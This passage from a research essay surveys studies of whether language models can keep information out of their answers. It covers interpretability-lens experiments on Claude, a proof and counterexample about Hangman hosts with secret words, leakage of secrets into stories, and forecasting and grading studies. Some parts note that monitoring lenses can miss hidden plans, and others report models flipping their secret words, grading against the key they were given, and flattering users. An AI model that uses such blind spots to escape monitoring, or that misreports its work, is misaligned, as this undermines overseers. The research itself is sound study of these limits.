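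Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the space of internal states. The "J-space" contains the states that researchers can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space is a small part of what a model computes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the J-space part of a state never accounted for more than 10% of the variation.

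To test whether this small part matters, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" scored highly on the lens. They then swapped the amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" in the model's states. For example, a state with five units of soccer and one of rugby would end up with one of soccer and five of rugby, with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

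They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part held 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

### Citrus fruit and a crooked painting

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the lens partway through the word "crookedly". Across a range of layers the top word was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes appeared. Other layers gave words for the activity, such as "thinking" and "imagine". In the last few layers the fruit words disappeared and the lens showed the next piece of "crookedly".

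When the instruction was instead to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". This is stronger evidence than the fruit example because neither number was in the prompt or the copied sentence, so the model had computed something and held it without writing it down.

The model can hold only a limited amount at once. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. It easily held two concepts at once, but had more trouble combining arithmetic with something else. The correct result appeared in 95% of trials when the arithmetic was the only silent task, and in 72% when the model also had to think about a concept.

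### Trying not to think of something

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the opposite instruction, telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task. The concept almost never reached the top of the lens anywhere in the copied text when the prompt didn't mention it. It did on some trials when the model was told to ignore it, though on far fewer than when the model was told to concentrate on it. They compare this with the "white bear" effect in people, who think of a white bear more often when told not to.

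But an instruction to ignore citrus fruit has to mention citrus fruit, so the instruction's own effect should be measured against a prompt that mentions the concept without giving any instruction about it. In the concept and arithmetic tasks, a bare mention was enough to put the target at the top of the lens on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. Compared with a bare mention, calling the concept irrelevant lowered its presence a good deal in every model, while forbidding the model to think about it made hardly any difference.

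So asking a model to ignore something can partly work, and the wording matters. A user who attaches an engineer's report might get better results by saying it is irrelevant to the first answer than by telling the model not to think about it. This is only suggestive, because a report is much longer than one concept, and these tests measured internal states while the model copied a fixed sentence, which was the same whether or not the concept was present internally.

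The lens sometimes showed what looks like a reaction to failure. In one test, the prompt told the model not to think about one of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but the concept nearly always appeared anyway. The word "damn" also reached the top five in 82% of these trials, and a word beginning with "fail" did in 93%. Neither appeared when the prompt told the model to think about the concept. In the version of the model without posttraining, the figures were 30% and 17%. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the assistant monitors its own thinking, but they have not shown that the failure produces these words. The prohibition alone might produce them.

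Avoiding a word can even require having it in the J-space. One prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. When the researchers removed the direction for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space's range, the model could still name France when asked for the country described. But when asked for a different country, it said "France" about five times as often as before. The model seems to have used the early representation to keep the word out of its answer. Similarly, a model that avoids giving the date in a report may be relying on that date to do so, like the invented Assistant C, which said 1931 more often because the report said 1934.

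### Information in use but not available for report

A model continuing a text with fixed-width lines usually breaks its own lines at about the right place, so it must keep track of line length in some form. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model such passages and found no numbers on the lens while it read and continued them. When they replaced every number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties, the line breaks did not move.

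When the prompt asked how long a line was, numbers appeared on the lens and the model answered "46". The same replacement now changed its answer to "65". When the prompt asked only for the first letter of that number, the model answered "F" for "forty-six", and the replacement changed this to "S". In that case the model used the number without writing it. The results were similar across 11 passages.

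A second set of tests used Spanish passages that didn't name the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed the question. The table gives examples from both sets.

| Task | Usual output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
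| Give the length of a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | F | S |
| Continue the text with line breaks | Breaks at about the right width | No change |

The line-length results show that information can influence what a model writes while the model is not ready to report it. The model used the line length throughout, but the length entered the J-space only when a question required it. The reverse happened with the codebook entries that small models could recite but not use. A model might use a number for formatting and still be unable to mention it.

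Finding a word on the lens doesn't show that the current output depends on it. In the language results, "Spanish" appeared on the lens about equally often in every task, including when the model just continued the passage. Changing it in that task had no effect, so the model must have been relying on some other representation of the language.

Both results matter when a model reports which sources affected its answer. It might write that an engineer's report had no effect. Even if that statement accurately reflects everything the model is ready to put into words, the report could have affected the answer by another route. The experiments show such a route only for routine tasks such as breaking lines and continuing a passage, and nobody has tested whether a date in a document can affect an answer this way.

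The J-space does seem to matter for reasoning in several steps. When the model is given the start of a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it continues with "8", and "spider" appears on the lens although the word isn't in the text. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the answer to "6". Over 50 questions of this kind, swaps changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

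Swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model used the animal as an intermediate step to work out the number, and that the swap did not work merely because the direction for "spider" contained some of the answer "eight".

The swaps worked better for some subjects than for others. In one test, the researchers exchanged one concept for another in 16 kinds of question, such as the capital, language or continent of a country. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words never worked at normal strength. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that showed up only weakly on the lens before the swap, so the model may have represented them in a form the lens can't read.

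In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on the two-step questions but hardly changed on sentiment judgments and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Written steps are in the context, so the model doesn't have to hold them internally.

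### Access consciousness

Philosophers have long distinguished information that only affects behavior from information that a person can reason with and report. In 1995 Ned Block introduced the term "access consciousness" for the second case. He calls a mental state access conscious if it is "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for the direct rational control of action, including speech (quoted in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Phenomenal consciousness, by contrast, is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in the state.

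Block's definition concerns only what information does, so researchers can in principle test whether a machine meets it. By this definition, the line length is not access conscious when the model uses it only to decide where to break lines. It comes closer when a question brings it into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues compare the first case to blindsight, in which people with damage affecting part of their visual field can point to an object there more accurately than chance but deny seeing it.

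The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. In one test, the researchers removed J-space content while the model described its own stream of consciousness, and its language became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when it described the feelings of a person opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, so the change is not good evidence that the model has experiences.

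The paper borrows its main comparison from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialized processes that mostly work separately. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote one of three commentaries that Anthropic invited. They argue that a conscious machine must be able to make selected information available for flexible use and to monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first requirement and the "damn" results are among the early signs of the second.

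They also list large differences between transformers and the brain. A transformer has no loops that sustain activity on their own, and no body. A conversation leaves no lasting trace in its weights, so they doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time. Dehaene and Naccache think that explaining how conscious information is processed would leave no separate problem of experience to solve, so they draw stronger conclusions from the results than Gurnee and colleagues do.

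Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, are more cautious. They accept that some of the model's representations are available for reasoning and report in a way that others are not. But these representations might reach the rest of the model through many unrelated mechanisms, in which case there would be no single workspace. They see some inconclusive signs of a unified system, such as attention heads that mostly pass on J-space content. They are highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness, partly because it may require biology or some other feature that the theory takes for granted in humans.

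### What the lens can miss

The lens has directions only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built other versions for longer words and phrases, but these take more computation and have other problems. The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. A reader who sees "report", "bridge" and "1934" can't tell whether the model accepts the date, doubts it or is trying to avoid it.

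The researchers can't make sense of some readings, including almost all of those from roughly the first third of the layers. They don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails there. They also can't explain how information gets into the J-space or predict which new tasks will need the J-space. For these reasons, they warn against treating an innocent reading as proof that a model has no hidden plan. A well-practiced plan might bypass the J-space, as line breaks do.

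Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, reproduced the central findings on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. He found the evidence for a store of intermediate results persuasive. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss things and produce false positives. On some of his prompts, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the evidence for a separate step was less clear there than in Claude.

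### Choosing a word and keeping it

In Hangman, one player chooses a secret word and the other guesses its letters. A model that hosts the game has to keep the same word from turn to turn without showing it. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 in November 2025. The model chose "GALAXY", according to the summary of its hidden reasoning, and printed six blanks. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the new reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the model said no. The ChatGPT and Claude versions they tried also hosted the game without a stored word, and said so only when the user asked directly.

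Baldelli and colleagues argue that this failure is unavoidable for what they call a public-only chat agent. Such an agent chooses each reply using only the visible conversation:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, xₜ is the user's latest message, and π gives the probability of each possible reply yₜ. In a "private state interactive task", the agent first chooses a secret s and must then answer by a fixed rule, R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). In Hangman the rule gives the positions of the guessed letter in the word. They set two conditions for doing the task properly:

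1. Hidden-state consistency: there is some fixed secret for which every reply is the one the rule requires.
2. Public underdetermination: until the rules of the game settle the secret, the visible conversation fits at least two possible secrets.

They prove that no public-only agent can guarantee both. To see why, suppose the player has guessed N, E and T, and the board shows "_ _ _ n e t".

1. The visible conversation fits both "planet" and "magnet".
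2. If the player guesses P, the rule requires a yes for "planet" and a no for "magnet".
3. The agent sees the same conversation whichever word is the secret, so its probabilities of saying yes and no are the same in both cases.
4. No single set of probabilities can guarantee a yes in one case and a no in the other.
5. So the agent must fail for at least one of the two words.

### An agent that the theorem overlooks

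The theorem as stated is false, and an agent with a fixed procedure is a counterexample. On every turn, the agent computes a word from the player's opening message and answers the latest guess as if that word were the secret. For this opening message, the word is always "planet". The agent stores nothing between turns and uses only the visible conversation, so it is public-only. Its replies are all correct for "planet", which satisfies the first condition, and the board still fits "magnet", which satisfies the second.

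The third step of the proof wrongly assumes that the secret could have been "magnet". The rules of Hangman allow that word, but this agent would never have chosen it. By definition, an agent is consistent if its replies are correct for some fixed secret, but the proof shows only that this agent can't give correct replies for every secret that fits the board.

The proof needs a further assumption: at some point, the visible conversation must leave the agent's own choice open, even for someone who knows exactly how the agent works. If S is the secret that the agent actually chose, then for two words s and s′ that require different replies,

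P(S = s | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ) > 0 and P(S = s′ | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ) > 0

With this assumption the argument works. The agent's reply depends only on the conversation, so once the conversation is fixed, the reply carries no further information about S. But the correct reply differs for the two words, and either could be the secret, so the agent will sometimes be wrong. The assumption holds when a model picks a word at random in its hidden reasoning and the software then discards that reasoning. "Galaxy" and "jungle" can both lead to the same six blanks, and nothing in the visible conversation shows which one the model picked.

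The corrected theorem still covers the ordinary game, in which the host can choose any word, but it leaves a workaround for someone who only wants a fair game. The recomputed word is secret from a player who can't run the model, although anyone with the same model and opening message could work it out. The word could vary between games if the procedure used the exact wording of the opening message.

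A transformer has a natural way to do this. Because of the causal mask, its internal states for the opening exchange are the same on every later turn, as long as the text up to that point is unchanged. If its states for the six blanks represent "planet", they will do so each time, and later tokens can attend to them. Gurnee and colleagues showed that models can use earlier states in a similar way. When they added the direction for "lightning" to a model's states for the user's message, the model named lightning only when it had to report an injected thought. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can reliably keep a word of its own choosing this way.

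### Splitting one conversation into several

To test consistency, Baldelli and colleagues had a simple program play four turns against each model, then copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, the program asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, it asked whether the secret was one of five candidate words, with a different candidate in each branch. The candidates included the revealed word, and all were supposed to fit the game so far. A model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the other four, and had not given the word away earlier.

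If the model has actually chosen "planet", it should give that word in one branch, confirm it in another and reject "magnet" in a third. The branches can't influence each other, so the model can't adjust its answer in one to match its answer in another. An agent that recomputed the same word in each branch, rather than storing it, would also pass, because the test measures only whether the word stays the same.

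In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and a medical student asked about symptoms. Each combination of model, method and task had 50 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed when the model had only the visible conversation, when it kept all its earlier reasoning, and when it had a short private memory that a separate step rewrote after each reply.

| Model | Hangman: visible only | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: private memory | Illness: visible only | Illness: reasoning kept | Illness: private memory |
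|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

When the models had only the visible conversation to work from, they nearly always failed at Hangman, though in different ways. GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several words. In the illness task, it more often rejected every candidate, including the illness it had named in the other branch. Its results were similar whether the Hangman conversation was split after two, six or eight turns.

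An agent that recomputed its word would have passed, so these failures were not inevitable. The models also tended to choose the same few words, which should have helped. GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed "planet", the 20B version "python" and Qwen3 235B "apple". Baldelli and colleagues note that a model that always took the most probable token would give a single secret for a fixed prompt. But each guess in a game adds to the prompt, which can change the most probable word. The experiments also used some randomness in choosing tokens. So the low scores show that these models don't reliably recompute a word, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

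### Giving the model a private notebook

Four existing memory systems for AI agents helped little at Hangman, where none scored above 14%. These systems save and retrieve what people and models have said, so their notes contained the rules and the letters the player had guessed, but not the secret word, which nobody had said.

Baldelli and colleagues built a private working memory, a short block of text that the software puts into the model's prompt on every turn and hides from the user. It has sections for plans, facts and current notes. In one game, the facts section contained the word "puzzle", and the notes listed the guessed letters and the three remaining lives. The memory usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, while keeping all the earlier reasoning took about ten times as much text.

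In the version shown in the table, a fixed step rewrote the memory after every reply, and Qwen3 32B passed 92% of its Hangman games. When the model chose whether to save anything, it passed only 12%. The memory barely improved Qwen3 32B's results on the illness task, in which the model had a strong tendency to reveal the diagnosis openly.

Some systems keep a model's hidden reasoning between turns, and several now do so by default. This already gives the model a kind of private memory, as long as it writes its word in that reasoning. The theorem doesn't apply to these systems because their replies depend on more than the visible conversation.

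Gemini suggested another remedy, printing a hash of its word at the start. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a word but hard to turn back into one. The player could then check at the end that the model had not switched words. But the model couldn't recover the word from the hash unless it could run a program that hashed every word in a dictionary until one matched.

With a private memory, the model no longer has to hold the word without writing it down, because the word is in its context on every turn, hidden from the player. This makes the word easy to keep, but it also lets the model attend to it in everything it writes, including replies that are supposed to give nothing away.

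## Keeping information out of an answer

A Hangman host has to use its secret word to check each guess and keep the word out of everything else it writes. Researchers have tested whether models can do this with three kinds of information in the context (secrets, irrelevant sentences and facts about people) and with facts in the weights.

### A secret word and an unrelated story

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked them for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

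No story contained its secret word, but five of the seven models still picked the right story 64% to 79% of the time. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening and polishes a great lens. In a harder test, the reader saw one story and had up to 20 guesses at the word. The table also covers a stricter instruction to avoid any theme or image connected with the word.

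| Model | Right story, "don't reveal" (%) | Right story, "actively hide" (%) | Exact word named, "don't reveal" (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 1 |

Asking for secrecy helped most models hide the word. When the prompt gave the word without asking the model to hide it, Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 picked the right story 97% to 100% of the time. Opus scored 78% with or without the instruction. A model could also recognize the clues in stories it hadn't written, since Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did.

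These rates give a minimum for the word's influence. Let D be the average difference between the stories a model writes with one secret and with another, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the measure of influence. Even an ideal reader is limited by

accuracy ≤ ½ + D

so an accuracy of 79% means that D is at least 0.29. This is a rough estimate, because the 420 comparisons for each model reuse just 15 stories. The effect also appeared with 15 randomly chosen nouns, though it was weaker, at 60% to 70% for the four models that had scored highest.

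### Writing away from the secret

With the stricter instruction, six of the seven models scored well below 50%. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at over 90 miles an hour. A reader looking for the "patience" story will naturally choose the other one. But a reader who is reliably wrong can correct this by reversing every choice, which for GPT-5.4 would raise the score to 91%. D is therefore at least 0.41, more than for any model under the milder instruction.

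Sonnet's stories show how avoidance can reveal a secret. Under the stricter instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever word it was hiding, but the story that hid "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. A reader couldn't guess the word from that story alone, but someone who had read the others could, because the lighthouse was missing.

Hiding made the exact word much harder to name. Readers found it in 45 of 210 attempts under the milder instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stricter one. The stricter instruction works fairly well for stopping someone from guessing the word, but it doesn't produce the story the model would have written with no secret.

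Telling a model to avoid everything connected with violins was never likely to remove the word's influence, because the instruction itself makes the story depend on the word. A model that obeyed perfectly would write about music less often than a model with no secret. The low scores show that avoidance is a kind of influence, but they don't show that models are unable to leave a word unused. A user who tells a model to stay away from the date in an engineer's report is making a similar mistake, and the model may behave like the invented Assistant C.

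### Why stories leak and short jokes do not

When Holtzman and West asked for a short joke, readers scored 46% to 55%, which is about chance. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. For the other four, it told a joke about a library, the same one it told whenever it had no secret. The atom joke might therefore reveal that Opus had a secret, but it gave almost no clue to the word.

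When Sonnet and DeepSeek wrote longer jokes, with three or four paragraphs of setup, the jokes leaked the secret about as much as stories did. Five-paragraph essays were about as long as the stories, but only Llama's leaked the secret, apparently through its choice of topic. When the secret was "violin", Llama wrote about the power of live music.

A story leaves many choices open, including its setting, characters and plot. If a model is equally likely to set the story in an office or an orchestra, even a slight influence from the word "violin" can decide which it uses. Holtzman and West suggest that models add little randomness of their own, and that a short prompt contains little else to influence these choices. Other influences in a longer prompt might obscure the secret, but they did not test this.

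Small biases in a writer's choices can add up to a clear signal. As a simplified example, suppose each choice in a story independently points to the right one of two words 60% of the time. A reader who goes by the majority will be right 60% of the time with one choice, 65% with three and 83% with 21. A stock joke involves hardly any choices, so it gives the reader little evidence.

Holtzman and West also gave models a decoy, a second word to focus on instead of the secret. For Llama, the reader's accuracy on the secret fell from 79% to 51%, but the reader could now identify the decoy with 71% accuracy. The shift was smaller for DeepSeek and Opus, and the decoy did not work for Sonnet. In 75 attempts to name a word from one story, readers found the secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes toward one concept at a time.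 This is weak evidence, because readers would have found both words only once or twice even if finding one had no effect on finding the other.

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. In Google's Gemma family, accuracy rose from 59% at 4 billion weights to 83% or more at 12 billion. Larger models may be better at keeping track of their instructions over a long text. But if the small models read their own stories, as in the main test, their low scores may reflect poor reading rather than less leakage.

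A model seems to leak protected information only when its task involves a choice that the information could influence, so an open-ended task isn't enough. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a number and then gave them harmless tasks. Tasks that called for other numbers revealed the most. Most of the models avoided the protected number, so a program trained on a model's past output could often work out which number was missing. Open-ended writing revealed almost nothing. A number such as 47 rarely suggests anything to put in a story, whereas a violin can suggest a setting.

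The request for secrecy helped make the number recoverable. When the context contained several numbers but the instruction was to keep only one of them secret, the program recovered that one far more often than chance and the others no more often than chance. With Opus, the number was easiest to recover when the instruction was emphatic. When the instruction was casual, Opus barely avoided the number and the program did not recover it. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the number regardless of how the instruction was worded.

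### Irrelevant text and a settled answer

Text can affect a model's answer even if it has nothing to do with the question. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put various sentences before prompts that a model can complete correctly without help, such as "The capital of Germany is". They measured the change in the logit for "Berlin", which is the model's score for that word before it is converted to a probability.

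| Text placed first | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A drop of 1.1 in the score of "Berlin" cuts its odds to a third against any token whose score stays the same. "Berlin" may still be the most likely answer, since its score starts well above the others. But in this example the longer sentence about computers lowered the score nearly as much as a false statement about the capital did.

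Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause in five open models, the largest with about 8 billion weights. The models' internal states for "Germany" still carried the usual associations, so the irrelevant sentence had not erased what they knew. The damage appeared at the last token, where the model predicts the answer. Certain attention heads, which they call "intrusion heads", gave part of their attention to the irrelevant sentence. The output of such a head has two parts:

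o = P + U

P comes from the irrelevant sentence and U from everything else, including the question. P made words related to computers more likely but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The score for "Berlin" fell mainly because the irrelevant sentence weakened the question's contribution, so U raised that score less than before.

They then blocked these heads from attending to the irrelevant text at the last token. If a fraction *a* of a head's attention had gone to that text, blocking it removes P and changes the output to U ÷ (1 − *a*). For example, if *a* is 40%, U is multiplied by about 1.67. Blocking about ten heads, or 1% of the total, recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text on four sets of math, general and medical questions.

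The losses depended heavily on the amount of irrelevant text. On questions that need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, Llama 3.1 8B got 68% right with only those paragraphs. It got 70% with two irrelevant paragraphs added, 44% with four and 18% with eight. Blocking the heads raised its score with eight to 47%.

These models had no instructions to ignore anything, and most had no training as assistants. The results therefore show that irrelevant text can influence an answer by default, but not whether a model could disregard it on request. Blocking attention works only if someone has already marked the text to block.

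### Answering as if without the information

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked models how they would have answered if they had not been told a particular fact. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had versions that stated the person's race and gender and a "blind" version that did not. They measured the logarithm of the odds of "yes", so a shift of 1.34 multiplies the odds by nearly four. The table gives the average distance from the blind answer.

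| Prompt that states race and gender | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the answers to the blind prompts. But those prompts contained no such instruction, so some of the distance may come from the instruction and not from race or gender. For example, asking Qwen to answer as if it didn't know made it much more likely to say yes in general.

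Comparing different people under the same instruction better isolates the effect of race and gender. On average, the differences by race and gender mostly shrank. With the redacted copy they were no longer detectable, though the answers were still far from the blind ones. So the models partly set the information aside, but the request itself changed their answers in another way. The averages can also hide opposite effects in particular cases. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 normally favored men but favored women when asked to answer as if it didn't know.

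Overcorrection was clearer in a second test, which used 60 disputes between two people. GPT-4.1 sided with whichever person was the user by an average of 9.34 on the same kind of scale. When the prompt told it not to be sycophantic, it sided against the user by 5.94. Sending the question to a fresh copy of the model without the biasing fact brought the answers closest to the blind ones, but the copy never saw the fact, so this doesn't show that a model can avoid using a fact in its context.

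Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, got mixed results with a simpler request. Four models attempted an impossible task and rated their own strain as they went. Their ratings fell after they used a tool that was described as resetting them to a neutral state but did nothing. When the prompt included an instruction to ignore the tool's wording and report only on the task, ratings still fell in two of the four models.

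### Forecasting events the model already knows

Researchers can't simply delete information from a model's weights and compare its answers before and after. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used forecasting questions to get around this. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Some were about events that all the models could have learned about in training, and the rest were about events after all their training data ended. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023.

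Li and colleagues scored each forecast as (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between them. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models have read far more about elections and wars.

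The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the problem. An automated check found no reference to later events in more than 98% of cases, and human reviewers mostly agreed with it on a sample. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. It answered 100% and cited the votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. Models trained for reasoning referred to later events slightly less often but had a larger remaining gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067.

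Part of the gap could arise because events in 2025 are further from January 2023 than events in 2023 are, so even a perfectly obedient model might find them harder to predict. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. The training data of DeepSeek-V3.2 extended past the last quarter of 2024, while that of GPT-5.1 ended before it. DeepSeek did better on questions from that quarter, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although it was slightly worse on events that neither model could have known about. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's knowledge was still affecting its forecasts.

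Better prompts may reduce the effect. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports both successes and limits for such instructions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports better results with prompts based on recall, with the largest improvement on counterfactual questions, where the forbidden knowledge is only causally related to the question.

### Graders who overrule the answer key

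Companies and researchers often use a language model to grade other models' answers against a key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models would follow the key when it was wrong. They swapped the correct answer in the key for a wrong one. If the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new key might name another goalkeeper or a random person. The grader then had to mark one answer that matched the new key and one that gave the original answer. The table gives the percentage of correct marks on science questions when the new key was a random answer of the same type.

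| Grader | Original key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

A grader that rejected every answer would score 50% here because half the answers don't match the key. Llama and Qwen2.5 scored well below that, so they must also have accepted some true answers that contradicted the key.

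The graders' task was to compare an answer with the key. A grader might reasonably suspect a mistake when the key named a random person, but it could report that and still make the comparison. The graders were able to follow this procedure, since their accuracy hardly fell when the wrong key matched what they believed. Accuracy also fell more for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to have learned firmly.

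More forceful instructions to follow the key reduced GPT-4o's loss on these science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2, although reasoning helped when the wrong key was plausible. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every set of questions.

### Does it follow that models cannot defer use?

Someone could argue from these results as follows.

1. A model defers its use of information only if the information makes no difference to what it writes before the agreed step.
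2. When researchers told models to leave information out of their answers, it still made a difference.
3. No other model or instruction would do better.
4. So models cannot defer use.

The first step follows from the definition of deferral, if we ignore negligible differences. Most of the experiments asked models to hold information back permanently, rather than until a later step. They are still relevant, because a model that can't keep information out of an answer at all can't keep it out of its first answer.

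The second step applies to the stories, the forecasts and many of the graders. It doesn't apply to the work on intrusion heads, where models weren't told to ignore anything. It also doesn't apply when models were told to avoid every theme connected with a word, because that instruction asked them to write differently because of the word.

The third step is the weakest. GPT-5 followed wrong answer keys almost as well as correct ones, and the instruction about dates removed most of the models' advantage on business questions. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, an instruction to use its own knowledge stopped GPT-5.5 from following most false sentences. These results show that the information's influence can be small, but none shows that it had no influence.

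Holtzman and West offer a more general reason to accept the third step. They argue that a model has to attend to a word to avoid it, and that this means the word can influence the output. But a model can attend to information without changing the text it writes. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence, the text didn't change because the copying task had already determined every word.

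Telling a model to hold information back doesn't guarantee that it will. The instruction is least reliable when the task leaves many choices open or the model knows the fact well. It isn't clear that better models will solve the problem. Reasoning made Qwen3 a much better grader, but the reasoning models were worse at simulating ignorance, and larger models leaked more information in stories.

These studies also did not test whether a model could hold information back and then use it. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes pairs of prompts that could help test this. The two prompts in a pair have the same document and question, and differ only in whether the instruction is to follow the document or prior knowledge. Giving a model the two instructions in turn would test both holding information back and using it later.

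### When a trace matters

Identifying a secret is easy for a reader who knows the possible secrets and compares two stories, but an outsider usually has one text and no list of candidates. In the single-story test, readers still named Opus's word in 14 of 30 attempts and GPT-5.4's word once. Opus's result would be a serious failure if the word were confidential.

Someone who knows the model well can detect more. Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus a random selection of facts about one user, such as a health condition, and had it write routine texts. They used a program trained on such texts to predict whether a particular fact had been in the context. At a false alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14.0% of the facts that were present, while a language model looking for explicit mentions detected 8.2%. The difference is modest for a single text but could matter to a company that sends thousands.

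A trace of information too small for a reader to notice can still spoil a measurement. When a researcher tests how well models forecast, a small advantage from remembered outcomes can make a weaker forecaster look like the better one. A user may also want a model's first answer as an independent check on an engineer's report. If the report makes the model even slightly more likely to give the report's date, the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. A slight influence does no harm if the user only wants a draft letter about the bridge.

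### How people manage

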